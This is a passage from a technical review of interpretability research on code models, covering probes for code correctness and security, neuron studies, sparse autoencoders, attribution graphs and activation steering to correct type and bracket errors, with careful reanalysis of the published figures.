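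Bui and colleagues also tried probing other layers and tokens. On standalone tasks, the best layer was 16 in CodeLlama-7B, 20 in DeepSeek Coder and 28 in Magicoder, each of which has 32 layers. On Magicoder's last layer, the probe did almost as well at the first token of the response as at the last. There is no code to judge at the first token, so the probe may mostly separate easy tasks from hard ones.

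One linear method compares correct and incorrect programs for the same task, which removes differences in task difficulty. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, found that the resulting direction identified correct programs better than the model's probabilities or its stated confidence. But in each training pair, the correct program was the benchmark's reference solution and the incorrect one came from a model, so the direction might partly distinguish the two sources' coding styles.

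Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested how much the result depended on such choices, using 576 combinations of method, prompt, token position, data and model. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks use external libraries, the best method used the mean difference, with activations averaged over the whole answer, and chose the correct program out of four 71% to 77% of the time. When the direction came from a different benchmark, accuracy for one model, Mistral-7B, fell from 73.5% to 36.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Averaging over the answer worked better than reading the last token on BigCodeBench, but worse on HumanEval.

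To remove differences of style, the researchers broke correct programs with small changes, such as replacing `==` with `!=`. The resulting direction accurately separated the BigCodeBench originals from their broken versions, but it did not help choose between the models' own attempts. The probe apparently detected small planted bugs rather than correctness in general.

Security probes face the same problem. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* trains a probe on vulnerable functions and their fixed versions, then tests it on real vulnerabilities of kinds absent from its training. The probe found signals that the same models missed when asked directly. Outside code, Wang, Wei and colleagues found in *False Sense of Security* that probes for malicious prompts relied on superficial patterns and performed poorly on unfamiliar data.

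### Reading individual neurons

Researchers can also examine neurons without training a classifier. In 2024, Haider and colleagues recorded the 50 pieces of code that most strongly activated each feed-forward neuron in CodeGen and PolyCoder, which each have 2.7 billion parameters and 327,680 such neurons. Neurons in early layers mostly responded to particular words, such as `assert`, while neurons in later layers often responded to a topic. For example, one in layer 14 of CodeGen was active on both `np.sin` and a comment containing an equation. Others had no obvious theme.

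When they set the numpy neurons' input weights to zero, CodeGen's accuracy on the token after `np.` fell from 61.1% to 41.1%, while its accuracy on other code fell from 61.5% to 58.1%. This suggests that the knowledge is partly separate. The separation was less clear for Java's `.get(` in PolyCoder, where accuracy fell by 24 percentage points on the target and 11 elsewhere.

"Localised" may be too strong a word. For numpy, 114,020 neurons, more than a third of the total, had at least one matching example among their top 50. That count may be too high, because the dot in the search pattern as printed, `np.`, stands for any character, so the pattern also matches words such as `input`. Haider and colleagues describe the share of neurons they switched off as small, and they left out neurons that responded to several unrelated things.

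In *Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons involved in judging whether code is malicious. They gave 1,500 malicious and 1,500 benign packages from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, to three general-purpose models trained to follow instructions (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B). They then amplified the neurons that helped detection and suppressed those that hindered it. This could raise accuracy, while doing the reverse pushed the models towards giving the same answer for every package. The size and consistency of the effects varied greatly between models.

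The interventions show that the neurons affect the verdict, but not that they detect malicious code. Neurons that raise the score for "malicious" regardless of the package could produce the same results. Suppressing them would make a model label everything benign, and amplifying them would raise accuracy if the model had been labelling too few packages malicious. It would be useful to check whether amplification widens the gap between the scores for malicious and benign packages or raises both equally.

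### From a probe to a causal test

A researcher can test whether a model uses what a probe has found by removing it. If w has length 1, the operation is

x becomes x − (w · x)w

This removes the part of the activation that lies along w and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The rest of the model then runs on the altered activation. If the output changes much more than it does after removing a random direction, the model probably uses that direction. If the output doesn't change, the model may not use the information, or may have another copy of it elsewhere.

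Another test changes the information to a different value. Jin and Rinard describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues did this with a model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. Li and colleagues used probes to change the board position represented in the activations, and the model's next moves fitted the altered board. This is stronger evidence than removing the information, because random damage would be unlikely to produce moves that suit a particular new position.

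The best direction for reading a property may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose the first number in an activation is the property plus some noise, and the second is the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its weight vector is w = (1, −1). But the property affects only the first number, so the mean difference between activations with and without the property is (1, 0). Adding w to the activation would also change the second number, which doesn't depend on the property.

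Probes can also be accurate at components that are not the most influential. When Yan and Yao zeroed attention heads, the heads with the best probes for insecure code did not have the largest effects. Vasson and colleagues found a similar gap between reading a property and controlling it. They added directions associated with variable roles while Gemma models wrote short Python programs. This often changed the variables' roles, but when they counted only programs that passed their tests, the chosen directions had no clear overall advantage over random ones. In one selected success, a function that only returned 0 became a working search and passed all three tests. In one failure, a correct check for whether one string contained another became a check for whether they were equal.

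## What do sparse features show that neurons and heads do not?

A probe can only find a property that a researcher has chosen and labelled in advance. Examining neurons one by one needs no labels, but many neurons have no single meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to Python syntax, academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text. Sparse autoencoders also need no labels, and they are meant to separate such properties.

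### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Suppose a model has only two neurons but has to represent three properties of code. It can give each property its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

| Property | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a loop | 1 | 0 |
| Inside a comment | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Uses numpy | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 changes with all three properties and neuron 2 with two of them, so neither neuron has a clear meaning. But the dot product of the activation with each property's direction still shows which property is present. Inside a loop, the three products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so setting negative values to zero leaves only the correct property.

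This becomes harder when several properties are present. For a comment inside a loop, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The products for the two properties that are present are positive, but half as large as they should be. If all three properties are present, the directions cancel out and the activation is zero. This arrangement, called superposition, therefore works only if few properties are present at once.

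### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

z = JumpReLU(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

The JumpReLU function keeps each number that is above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature, much like a neuron's write vector. Training minimises

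loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, and ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

In the toy example, let the encoder and decoder both use the three directions, with a threshold of 0.1. Code inside a loop gives z = (1, 0, 0), which rebuilds the activation exactly, so the loss is λ. A comment inside a loop gives z = (0.5, 0.5, 0), which rebuilds only half of the activation, so the loss is 0.25 + 2λ.

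Real dictionaries are much larger. Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders from Google DeepMind, includes dictionaries of 16,384 features for each layer of Gemma-2 2B, where each activation vector has 2,304 numbers.

The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few features but doesn't require the features to make sense to people. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and describes two common problems. One concept can be split among several features, and a specialised feature can take over part of a broader one. For example, a general "loop" feature might stay inactive on `while` loops because another feature covers them, so an inactive feature doesn't prove that the information is absent. Some interpretability scores are also about as high for features from models with random weights as for features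 from trained models.

To edit a feature, a researcher changes its strength from z to z′ and adds only the difference to the original activation:

x becomes x + (z′ − z)W_dec

Using the decoder's output instead would also discard whatever the autoencoder did not reconstruct, and that loss could be mistaken for an effect of the edit.

In an early example on code from 2024, Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on programming errors in several languages. When they set the feature to a high value on correct code, the model predicted an error message.

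### Features that predict wrong answers

Tahimic and Cheng used Gemma Scope to look for features linked to correctness in the base version of Gemma-2 2B. The model attempted problems from MBPP, a benchmark of about 1,000 short Python tasks. Each prompt contained a description and three tests, and an answer counted as correct if it passed all three. They used half of the problems to choose features, 10% to set thresholds and steering strengths, and 40% for testing.

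They read the features at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. Unlike the feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, these features can't respond to a bug in the answer. At most they reflect something about the task, or the model's handling of it, that makes an error likely.

They discarded features that were often active on general text, then searched the rest across all 26 layers. For prediction, they compared how strongly each feature was active before correct and incorrect answers, and chose the features with the largest t-statistics (the difference in averages divided by its standard error). For steering, they compared how often each feature was active. The feature they chose to steer towards correct answers, in layer 16, was active 22.1 percentage points more often before correct answers than before incorrect ones.

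The two predictors had t-statistics of 5.09 and 5.68. These would be convincing for a single feature, but the dictionaries contain about 426,000. Even if no feature were related to correctness, the highest of that many normally distributed scores would be about 4.7. The features' performance on the test problems is therefore better evidence.

There, the feature for incorrect answers had an F1 score of 0.821, which Tahimic and Cheng describe as reliable. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong answers that are flagged:

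F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

But the model solved only 29.9% of the problems, so flagging every answer would give a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.824. The feature flags almost every answer and scores slightly lower. The published rates are consistent with it flagging about 381 of 388 test problems.

| What the feature predicts | Model | F1 | F1 from the same prediction for every answer |
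|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Base | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Incorrect | Instruction-tuned | 0.772 | 0.762 |
| Correct | Base | 0.504 | 0.460 |

Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents errors but not correctness. The last column suggests otherwise, since the feature for correct answers improves more on its baseline than the feature for errors does. Both features also had an AUROC of about 0.6. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. Each feature therefore carries a little information, and their F1 scores differ mainly because the model is wrong so often. When the researchers made the model's sampling more random, the F1 for errors rose to 0.986, but flagging every answer as wrong would score the same if 97% of the answers were wrong.

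In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the sparse features of buggy Java functions and their corrected versions. Their best F1 scores on three datasets were 0.67, 0.76 and 0.89. Half of the examples were buggy, so the lowest score is no better than the F1 of 0.667 from flagging every function. The highest score comes from a dataset with only 90 bugs, which leaves about 36 functions for testing. The baselines were classifiers that read the code itself, so the study doesn't show whether sparse features work better than a probe on the original activations.

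### When steering does more harm than good

To steer the model towards correct answers, Tahimic and Cheng added 29 times the layer-16 feature's direction to the residual stream. In one success, the original function returned zero for every character in a string instead of counting them, and the steered version counted them correctly. Overall, steering fixed 4.04% of the wrong answers and broke 14.66% of the right ones.

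Whether this helps depends on the model's pass rate, p. Steering fixes a share (1 − p) × 0.0404 of all answers and breaks a share p × 0.1466. These are equal when

p = 0.0404 / (0.0404 + 0.1466) = 0.216

At these rates, steering helps only a model that solves fewer than 21.6% of the problems. Gemma solved 29.9% without steering, so steering made it worse. The rates correspond to 11 answers fixed and 17 broken, which lowers its pass rate to 28.4%.

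Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the error feature predicts a wrong answer. This would help only if at least 78.4% of the flagged answers were wrong. In fact, 70.3% were, almost the same share as among all answers. A stricter threshold might work, although an AUROC of 0.6 leaves little room for improvement. Tahimic and Cheng also chose the steering strength that fixed the most errors, without counting the correct answers it broke, so weaker steering might do less damage.

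In a separate experiment, they removed the direction permanently. For a direction d of length 1, every matrix W that writes to the residual stream changed as follows:

W becomes W − Wdᵀd

After this edit, the model could no longer write anything along d. The edit broke 83.6% of the previously correct answers, compared with 19.0% when Tahimic and Cheng removed the direction of one control feature from layer 1. They conclude that the direction is necessary for generating code, and the large gap supports this. The gap does not show that the direction represents correctness, because removing a direction that the model needs to start writing any code would give the same result. The edited model often wrote only comments or nothing at all, and the feature mainly promotes spaces, tabs and comments.

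One control feature is also too few. Removing a direction does more damage if the model's activations have a large component along it, and Tahimic and Cheng did not match the two directions for this. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, show that conclusions can depend on such matching. They copied the same group of grammar features between sentences, calculating the feature strengths in two ways. In Llama-3.1-8B, the reference method changed the model's preferred verb in 175 of 304 cases. The other method failed to change it in 11 of those 175 when they equalised the size of the change to the activations, and in none when they equalised the effect on the model's output probabilities. A better control for the coding experiment would be a set of random directions, each accounting for about as much of the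 activations as the chosen one.

Removing the control direction also fixed 5.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 4.04% for steering and 2.2% for removing a direction chosen for its link with errors. Some wrong answers apparently become right under almost any disturbance, so some of the fixes from steering may have little to do with the chosen feature.

Steering also raised the share of attention on the prompt's tests by 14.6 percentage points at the layer where it was applied. Tahimic and Cheng therefore recommend that programmers put more effort into test examples than into long descriptions. This may be good advice, but they did not check it by changing the prompts.

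### Tracing a computation with transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one point in the model, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder instead imitates a feed-forward block. It reads the block's input x and predicts the block's output m through a set of sparse features f:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

m̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here σ sets most features to zero, and training brings the prediction m̂ close to m. Every feature reads from one fixed direction and writes to another. Because few features are active at a time, a researcher can trace one feature's output into the next feature's input, which is much harder with thousands of active neurons.

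An attribution graph maps these connections for a single prompt. The method first adds the transcoder's error, m − m̂, back to its prediction, so that the output matches the real model exactly. It then holds the attention and normalisation at their values from that run. The remaining path between features is linear, so feature i contributes the following to the input of a later feature j:

contribution = aᵢ × (rⱼ · Jwᵢ)

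Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, wᵢ is the direction it writes, rⱼ is the direction that feature j reads, and J describes how the fixed layers in between transform the signal. If aᵢ is 3 and the product in brackets is 0.2, feature i contributes 0.6 to feature j's input, which is 60% if the total input is 1.0. The last step is to remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the output.

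Because the attention is fixed, the graph cannot show why a head attended to one token and not another. Whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce appears as "error nodes", which have no interpretation.

### Judging a line of code by its graph

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used these graphs to predict whether individual lines of code were correct. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2 2B wrote solutions to MBPP tasks in Python, Java and C++, and the researchers built a graph for each line. They summarised each graph in numbers such as how many features were active, how densely they were connected and how much influence came from error nodes. A classifier based on decision trees predicted correctness from these numbers.

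| Language | Lines labelled wrong | AUROC of CodeCircuit | Best baseline | Best CodeCircuit classifier trained on another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18.4% | 79.9 | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| Java | 38.3% | 68.1 | 57.5 | 62.2 |
| C++ | 33.2% | 72.2 | 59.1 | 59.3 |

AUROC is on a scale of 0 to 100 here, so random guessing scores 50. The classifiers clearly beat the baselines when the training and test languages were the same, but they still raise many false alarms for practical use. At the threshold where it catches 95% of the wrong Python lines, the classifier also flags 78% of the correct ones.

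According to He and colleagues, errors leave similar traces in every language. But most of their classifier's advantage over the baselines disappears when it is tested on a language it wasn't trained on. When trained on Java and tested on C++, it beats the best baseline by only 0.2 points. The baselines used the model's output probabilities or changes in its activations between layers. None was a trained probe like the one Bui and colleagues used, so building the graphs may not be necessary.

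The labels are a more serious problem. GPT-4o judged each line by reading it, with instructions to mark the first line that failed to meet the task's requirements, and every line after it, as wrong. The last line of a program is therefore more likely to be labeled wrong than the first, even if it contains no mistake. Later lines also follow more text, so they probably produce larger graphs. A classifier could therefore do well by estimating a line's position in the program. He and colleagues report that the AUROC rose from about 80 to nearly 92 as programs became longer, which would also happen if the classifier relied on position. They could test this by training a classifier on line numbers alone.

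He and colleagues also tested whether changing a feature could correct an error. The model was writing a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range it is searching. It wrote `high = mid` instead of `high = mid - 1`, which can make the search loop forever. They used the graph to identify a feature in the middle layers, which they interpret as a tendency towards "greedy matching". When they set it to zero, the model wrote the correct line and completed the function correctly.

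This shows that one feature can change one line of code. The researchers mention other successes from amplifying features but give no success rate or comparison with suppressing other features. If the two versions of the line had similar scores, many small disturbances might have produced the same correction. Even a reliable correction might bypass the original mistake. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe such a case from an earlier experiment, in which an intervention changed a model's answer through a normally inactive pathway.

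### Recognising vulnerable C and C++ code

Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, used the same tracing software to study how Gemma-2 2B decides whether code has a security flaw. Their dataset had 472 C and C++ functions, half of them vulnerable. They then ablated parts of the model and retested it on functions that it had originally classified correctly:

| Part ablated | Vulnerable functions still classified correctly | Safe functions still classified correctly |
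|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The starting accuracy was 100% because the researchers excluded the functions the model had misclassified. The percentages are consistent with 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions remaining. If those were all of the model's correct answers, it had recognised only 35% of the vulnerable functions and 94% of the safe ones. That would mean the model was strongly inclined to answer "safe", and damage that made it do so even more often would look like a loss of the ability to find flaws. This could explain the results for layers 6 and 10 and for the 20 neurons, but not for layers 7 and 11, where accuracy also fell sharply on safe code.

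The 20 neurons were those in layer 7 whose average activation rose most on vulnerable code. Switching off so few neurons had a large effect, but the researchers did not compare it with the effect of switching off 20 other neurons in that layer.

Al Atiiq and colleagues propose that the model detects vulnerabilities indirectly, labeling code vulnerable when certain heads, which they call "safety detectors", don't respond. These heads focus sharply on particular tokens in safe code and spread their attention more evenly over vulnerable code. If the proposal were right, removing such a head should make the model answer "vulnerable" more often. Removing head 2 in layer 0, one of the five they identify, had the opposite effect. Nearly 40% of the vulnerable functions lost their correct label, while safe functions were hardly affected.

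Little of this evidence comes from sparse features. In the graph for one vulnerable function, 16.1% of the 9,944 nodes were active, which the researchers take as a sign that a small circuit produces the verdict. But transcoders keep most features inactive on any input, so a graph for an unrelated task might be just as sparse. The ablations removed layers, heads and ordinary neurons, so they did not test whether any single sparse feature affects the verdict.

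### Do sparse features steer better than simpler methods?

A researcher who already has contrasting examples can make a steering vector directly from them. Sparse features are worth the extra effort for steering only if they work better than that vector or reveal something the researcher would not have thought to look for.

In 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark in which a model has to work a given concept, such as baseball, into its answers. Steering with sparse features did worse than several simple methods, and prompting did best. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that poor feature labels were part of the reason. The original labels came from a language model's descriptions of the features. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Steering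 then came close to LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, but still did worse than prompting.

They tested only the features that best matched a tag, so the results show that some concepts have a feature that steers well. But a programmer correcting a particular fault needs a feature for that fault, and the dictionary may not contain one.

Results on other tasks are mixed. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, selected features whose activity while the model was answering went with correct answers, then added one from each layer of Gemma-2 2B. The table compares this with steering vectors made from contrasting examples and with fine-tuning:

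| Benchmark | Unchanged model | Sparse features | Contrasting examples | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 52.2 | 55.5 | 55.1 | 55.8 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 46.6 | 73.8 | 43.1 | Not reported |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 54.4 | 40.3 | Not reported | 47.0 |

The three methods performed almost equally on MMLU. Sparse features had a clear advantage on refusals, although the result for contrasting examples varied widely between runs. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out several steps, sparse features made performance worse on average, and the results were very unstable. The GSM8K result may be the most relevant to code, because writing a program is also a long task in which one early mistake can spoil the answer.

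Lamsiyah and colleagues report a larger difference on CLaS-Bench, which tests whether steering can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen human language. A direction calculated from the original activations scored 84.5, and one from sparse features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the features may not account for the whole gap.

One comparison did involve code, for a company that in late 2024 wanted a model to write fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs, without using regular expressions. For this project, Sieve, Tilde Research trained sparse autoencoders for three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions, which took about nine hours on one A100 graphics processor. The project used the features to detect regular expressions and steer the model away from them. According to the interpretability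 researcher Sam Marks, the company had already tried better prompts and asking a second model to rewrite the tests, and the developers also compared the features with directions from supervised probes. The project's report concluded that the sparse features beat the baselines.

Regular expressions are an easier target than incorrect code because they look distinctive and the model only has to avoid them. Correct programs don't share a distinctive look, and a direction that fixes one wrong answer may be unrelated to the mistake in the next.

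## Can coding errors be corrected by changing activations during generation?

When Tahimic and Cheng steered a model towards correct programs in general, they broke more answers than they fixed. Two studies of narrower errors had much better results without changing the model's weights. One corrected wrong type annotations by adding a steering vector, and the other corrected miscounted closing brackets by amplifying attention heads.

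### Building a steering vector

A steering vector v is usually a mean difference, which is the average activation on examples of the wanted behaviour minus the average on examples of the unwanted behaviour, both read at the same layer and token position.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two common versions of activation steering. Activation Addition computes a vector from a single pair of prompts and adds it at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every position during generation. Averaging reduces the effect of unintended differences between the prompts in each pair.

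Suppose that activations have only two numbers, and that a model predicts a variable's type in three programs, before and after someone replaces the names in them with meaningless ones:

| Program | Original names, right type | New names, wrong type | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 4) | (1, 3) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
| Average | (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, 0) |

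The second number rises in one program and falls in another, so these changes cancel out, and v = (2, 0).

Now suppose that the right type's lead over the wrong one is the first number minus 1.5. A fourth renamed program has the activation (0.5, 3), so the lead is −1 and the model answers wrongly. Adding αv changes the lead to 2α − 1:

- With α = 0.25, the lead is −0.5 and the answer is still wrong.
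- With α = 1, the lead is 1 and the answer is right.
- With α = 5, the lead is 9, but the activation is now (10.5, 3).

In this toy model, a larger α is always better. In a real model, a value of 10.5 would be far outside the usual range, and the later layers might produce nonsense.

*Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) uses the same method to steer models towards another programming language or library, and Yan and Yao used it to steer them towards more secure code.

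### Choosing the layer, strength and token position

Researchers usually choose the layer and strength by trial and error. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) describes a careful method, tested on four general-purpose models and seven behaviours, such as flattering the user and refusing requests. Raj tried every layer at strengths of 1 and −1, then tested nine strengths at each of nine layers around the best one, and kept the layer with the largest effect. Raj then chose the strength with the largest effect that kept losses on three benchmarks of knowledge and common sense within a limit, and tested the chosen settings on new examples without further adjustment.

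The effects on behaviour carried over well to new examples, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets. Side effects were harder to control. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both had a clear effect and stayed within the limit on the new examples, compared with 72.7% with a limit of 3 points. The test was strict because the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to stay within the limit. But some settings that passed still damaged abilities outside the three benchmarks, so anyone steering a code model should also measure its coding ability.

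The typical size of activations varies between layers, so the same α can be a large change at one layer and a small one at another. Raj also reports the length of the added vector relative to a typical activation. Yan and Yao divide the vector by the activations' standard deviation, so that a strength of 1 is a shift of about one standard deviation. They try strengths from 1 to 10. According to *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), many studies have found that a single fixed strength often works poorly across inputs.

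Where the researcher reads the activations also matters. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared several choices on tasks such as mentioning a given subject or using many emojis. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over answers that already showed the behaviour. They conclude that the best activations come from just before the model produces the behaviour, though averaging over the prompt and answer together reached 43%, so other choices can work too. Their conclusion suggests that the best activations for producing a type or a closing bracket would come from the token just before it.

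### Correcting wrong type annotations

Python and TypeScript let programmers state the type of a variable but don't require it. If a function begins `def is_palindrome(s:` and its body reverses `s` and compares the result with the original, the missing type is `str`. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) tested whether steering could correct errors in predicting such missing types. They used five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters: CodeLlama Instruct, Qwen 2.5 Coder, Llama 3.2 Instruct and two sizes of StarCoderBase.

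They started with real programs from GitHub for which the model predicted the right type. They then made random edits, one after another, until the prediction was wrong. There were four kinds of edit:

- renaming a function argument
- deleting a different type annotation
- renaming a type defined in the program
- giving a built-in type a new name

None of these edits changes what the program does, but in one 70-line Python file, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed a model's predicted type from `dict` to `Repository`, which the model had made up.

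For each kind of edit, Lucchetti and Guha built the vector from hundreds of pairs of original and edited programs. They read the activations at the last token before the type, then subtracted the average for the edited programs from the average for the originals. To keep the vector from simply promoting a common type such as `str`, they limited how often each type appeared. They then added the vector at up to five neighbouring layers and tested each model on sets of 100 other edited programs, all of which the model had got wrong.

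Steering worked best in the later middle layers, and better with five layers than with one. On TypeScript programs made with all four kinds of edit, it corrected 50% to 60% of the predictions, depending on the model. When the edits only renamed types, it corrected up to 80%.

The first version of the study, which Lucchetti and Guha released in 2024, gives exact figures for the StarCoderBase models. These are the shares of wrong Python predictions that became right:

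| Edits | 1B model, steering | 1B model, random vector | 7B model, steering | 7B model, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types renamed | 90% | 10% | 84% | 7% |
| Annotations deleted | 48% | 20% | 49% | 11% |
| Variables renamed | 24% | 17% | 20% | 11% |
| All edits | 36% | 16% | 50% | 10% |

The steering vector did far better than a random one when the edits renamed types. Its advantage was much smaller when they renamed variables, and the smaller model showed almost none on TypeScript (29% versus 26%).

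Random vectors probably corrected some predictions because the researchers stopped editing each test program as soon as the model's prediction became wrong. The right type was therefore often likely to be a close second. Ordinary mistakes may be harder to correct. The model also mispredicted the type in every test program, so the scores don't measure how many correct predictions the same vector would break.

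Some wrong predictions were valid but imprecise. For example, a model might predict `any`, which accepts every value, or `dict` where the programmer wrote the more specific `Config`. Steering tended to correct fewer predictions in tests where more of the wrong types still passed the type checker (correlation −0.69). Lucchetti and Guha conclude that their vectors help a model predict types but don't make its predictions more precise.

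### Using a Python vector on TypeScript

Lucchetti and Guha also tested vectors built from one language on programs in the other. The 2024 version gives these results for the 1B model:

| Edits | Python programs, Python vector | Python programs, TypeScript vector | TypeScript programs, TypeScript vector | TypeScript programs, Python vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types renamed | 90% | 85% | 75% | 77% |
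| Annotations deleted | 48% | 38% | 41% | 36% |
| Variables renamed | 24% | 24% | 29% | 20% |
| All edits | 36% | 27% | 51% | 34% |

The published version covers all five models and describes vectors from the other language as nearly as effective as vectors from the same language. This is fair for renamed types, but with all edits, the 1B model kept only a little over half of the advantage over a random vector. On Python programs, for example, a random vector corrected 16%, and the advantage over it fell from 20 points to 11 when the vector came from the other language.

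Lucchetti and Guha conclude that models learn a way of predicting types that works in both languages, but that unusual code can fail to activate it. The results suggest that the two languages share something useful, but the researchers made the same kinds of edit in both, so the vectors might instead cancel a general signal that the code looks strange. Building a vector from programs with deleted annotations and testing it on programs with renamed types could distinguish between these explanations.

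They also tried putting two solved examples of edited programs in the prompt, which almost always corrected fewer predictions than steering did. This comparison gives steering an advantage, because each vector drew on hundreds of pairs and the chart shows steering's best result. In the 2024 version, fine-tuning the 1B model on Python programs with renamed types matched steering after one pass through the training data. Steering can therefore be as good as fine-tuning, at least on the edits where it works best.

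### Reliable and unreliable heads

A single vector is poorly suited to correcting closing brackets because the number needed varies from line to line. A vector that always promotes `))))` would cause errors on lines that need fewer. Rai and colleagues therefore amplified attention heads whose output already depended on the line.

The first experiment tested each head and neuron separately in seven models. It used a form of direct logit attribution to check whether the component's output gave the right bracket token a higher score than the three alternatives. A component counted as reliable if it did this at least 70% of the time on more than one of the four tasks, which needed one, two, three and four closing brackets. Of CodeLlama-7b's 1,024 heads, 27 reached 70% on a single task, six on two tasks and one on all four. Most components were also unselective, often raising the scores of right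 and wrong tokens together.

Rai and colleagues argue that errors occur when the unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones. Suppose a line needs four closing brackets. The reliable heads raise the lead of `))))` over `)))` by 1.2, and the other components lower it by 1.5. The lead is −0.3, so the model writes too few brackets. Multiplying the reliable heads' output by 1.5 raises their contribution to 1.8. The lead becomes 0.3, so the model writes all four brackets.

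They ranked the heads by how many tasks each could do, then by F1 score. They used separate examples to choose how strongly to amplify the top heads. They amplified the same heads at every token and for all four tasks, so they did not need to know how many brackets a line required.

| Model | Three brackets, before | Four brackets, before | After amplifying up to 60 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | About 100% on three, little gain on four |
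| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | About 100% on both |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | About 100% on both |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | About 100% on both |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | About 100% on both |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | About 100% on both |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | About 100% on both |

Accuracy on the one- and two-bracket tasks stayed almost perfect, so the repair did more than make the models write extra brackets. For GPT-2 Large and the four bigger models, ten heads were enough to reach about 100% accuracy on the four-bracket task.

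The test was very narrow, however. Every prompt asked the model to print a number, usually inside nested calls to `str`, and the test prompts for each task differed from the training prompts only in the number. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may exaggerate the benefit.

The results are good evidence that the amplified heads can produce the right answer, but weaker evidence that the unreliable components cause the errors, because Rai and colleagues strengthened the reliable heads instead of weakening the others. Katzy and colleagues found that removing some heads can increase the number of correct completions, which fits the idea that unreliable components cause errors, but they studied different models and tasks. GPT-2 Small is also hard to explain because, like GPT-2 Medium, it had one head that was accurate on four brackets, yet amplifying its heads did not solve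 the task.

To check for side effects, Rai and colleagues ran HumanEval after amplifying 20 heads. CodeLlama solved one fewer problem, Pythia solved one more, and Llama2 solved nine more, rising from 11.58% to 17.07%. With up to 60 heads amplified, CodeLlama and Pythia lost 1 to 1.5 percentage points. These results rule out severe damage but not a small loss. They also don't show whether fewer bracket errors caused Llama2's gain.

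### What the successful repairs have in common

Both repairs changed a short piece of code at a known position. Each closing bracket sequence in these tests was a single token, and a type is usually only a few tokens long. Steering a whole program is harder because the vector also affects many tokens that were already correct.

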